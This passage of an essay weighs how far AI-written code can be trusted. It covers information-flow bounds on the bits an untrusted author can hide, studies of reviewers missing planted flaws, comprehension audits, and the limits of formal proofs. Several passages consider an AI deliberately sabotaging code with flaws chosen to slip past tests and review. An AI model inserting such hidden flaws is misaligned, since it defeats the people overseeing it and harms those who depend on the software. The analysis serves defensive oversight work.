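Two programs can meet the same specification and still differ, so the specification leaves an untrusted author some choice. Quantitative information flow, a branch of security theory, offers a way to bound that choice.

Suppose that a checker accepts any of *N* outputs and rejects everything else. Suppose also that the author knows a secret, which an observer could guess in one attempt with probability *p*. The observer sees which output the author delivered and guesses again. The best strategy is to have one guess ready for each possible output. Each guess is correct with probability at most *p*, so

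chance of guessing the secret after seeing the output ≤ *N* × *p*.

One bit of information can at most double the chance of a correct guess. The author's choice among *N* outputs therefore carries at most log₂ *N* bits.

The lock's function can illustrate this. `if a ≥ b then a else b` and `if b > a then b else a` give the same result for every pair of delays. If a program has 20 places where its author can choose independently between two equivalent forms, and everything else is fixed, the number of acceptable programs is

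2 × 2 × … × 2 = 2²⁰ = 1,048,576,

and the choice carries at most log₂ 2²⁰ = 20 bits.

Those bits may not reach the customer. If the compiler translates both forms into the same instructions, all 1,048,576 programs become one binary, and the author's choice conveys log₂ 1 = 0 bits. An author who can also refuse to deliver still has two options, which is one bit, so even a fully determined answer doesn't quite meet Goguen and Meseguer's condition for having no influence.

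An untrusted AI can safely write proofs for the same reason. Claude could have proved Fermat's Last Theorem in countless ways, but someone who relies only on the checker's verdict receives a yes or a no, at most one bit of information.

A small number of bits can still do serious harm, because the formula depends only on how many options the author had, whatever their effects. If the lock's specification didn't mention a delay after wrong codes, a single bit could determine whether the lock had one. Twenty bits can record any six-digit code, since there are only a million such codes. The bits also add up across components, so 1,000 components with 20 bits each could carry 20,000 bits.

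For ordinary software, *N* is usually too large for the bound to be useful, because a specification of what a program does seldom limits its length or unused code. The bound is more informative for a narrow task, such as choosing among a few approved settings.

### Testing and review where there is no proof

Most software has not been proved correct, so its users depend on testing and review. Tests are good at finding crashes, but Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that logic bugs, in which a program breaks its own rules, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. It compares four ways of using language models to find these bugs, and the simplest worked best.

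Tests are weaker still if the same AI wrote them. *Fable 5 wrote a Windows kernel in 38 minutes* (Suiche, 2026) describes an AI-written operating system core of about 5,100 lines that started in an emulator and passed all its own tests, but calls it an artifact "of unknown correctness". An author who misunderstands a requirement can make the same mistake in both the code and the tests. For this reason, Philipp relied on exchanges with independent programs such as OpenSSH.

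Experts can also miss a flaw for years. Axiom, a company that offers formal verification, describes a flaw in the cryptocurrency protocol Orchard that went undetected through four years of testing and audit. A security researcher found it in a targeted review using one of Anthropic's models.

Experiments with planted flaws show better what reviewers miss, because the researchers know which flaws are there. In 2021, Larissa Braz and colleagues asked 146 people, most of them experienced developers, to review code that failed to check its input properly, a common and well-understood weakness. Sixty (41 per cent) could not find it even after a warning that it was there. In a second experiment, with 150 people, Braz and colleagues found that asking reviewers to focus on security made them about eight times as likely to detect a flaw. Adding a checklist brought no significant further improvement.

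The request to look for security problems takes almost no effort, so any project that accepts AI-written code should make it. But an AI deliberately hiding a flaw would probably not choose such a familiar one, so detection rates for sabotage may be lower than these.

Reviewers also have more to read. Bodkin and colleagues found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code while reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. The comment rate is only a rough measure of attention, since a careful reviewer may find nothing to comment on. But they also quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

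### Auditing what people understand

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which test whether the people responsible for a piece of AI research or code understand it. Auditors from outside the team choose a piece of work and study it before telling the team. They then question the team for perhaps 90 minutes, as in an oral examination. Team members may use AI to find and display material, but not to answer questions. They have to show what they understood when they approved the work, not what they have learned since.

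The team can pass the work, pass it with conditions or fail it. After a failure, the company must pause every release that depends on the work until the team has fixed the problem. Repeated failures can force the company to withdraw earlier releases.

If a fraction *f* of all work would fail, the chance that *n* randomly chosen audits include at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Bodkin and colleagues use this to calculate how many audits a company needs:

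| Share of work that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding a failure | For 90% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

A company could therefore detect a widespread loss of understanding with a modest number of audits. Finding a single act of sabotage is much harder. If an AI had tampered with one of 1,000 pieces of work, a random audit of 17 would have a 1.7 per cent chance of including it. Even then, the team might explain the piece well without knowing about the flaw, just as Braz's reviewers missed flaws in the code they were reviewing. Audits are better suited to keeping human review meaningful than to checking any particular component.

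### Whether origin still matters

Kleppmann would choose AI-generated code with a proof over handwritten code with "all its artisanal bugs". On this view, a customer who knows what a program does has no reason to ask who wrote it.

The main objection is that nobody ever proves everything a program does. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, point out that a checked proof covers only its own model and specification. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, likewise distinguishes meeting a stated specification from being right about the world, and tries to prove only that a result meets the specification. Suiche adds that verification cannot settle who is liable for an AI-written kernel or who will repair it.

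How much it helps to know who wrote a component depends on how much its specification leaves open. The specification for the function that picks the longer delay fixes the result for every input, so knowing the author would add almost nothing. Nobody is likely to have a specification for the lock's complete firmware that rules out every kind of harm.

The author's intent matters in that gap. A careless author makes mistakes more or less at random, and many of them soon break something, as the swapped values did when Philipp's program first exchanged data with OpenSSH. A hostile author can search for behaviour that is harmful, allowed by the specification and unlikely to show up in tests. The same proof is therefore weaker evidence of safety if the author may be hostile. An untrusted origin is a good reason to look harder at whatever a proof leaves out, but a trusted human name is not a reason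 to skip that check, as xz showed.

Customers can do this only if they know what the proof leaves out. Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, wants developers of verified software to state exactly what they verified, against which specification, and what they assumed. With such a statement, the lock's maker could accept the proved functions from anyone and ask about authorship only for the rest of the firmware.
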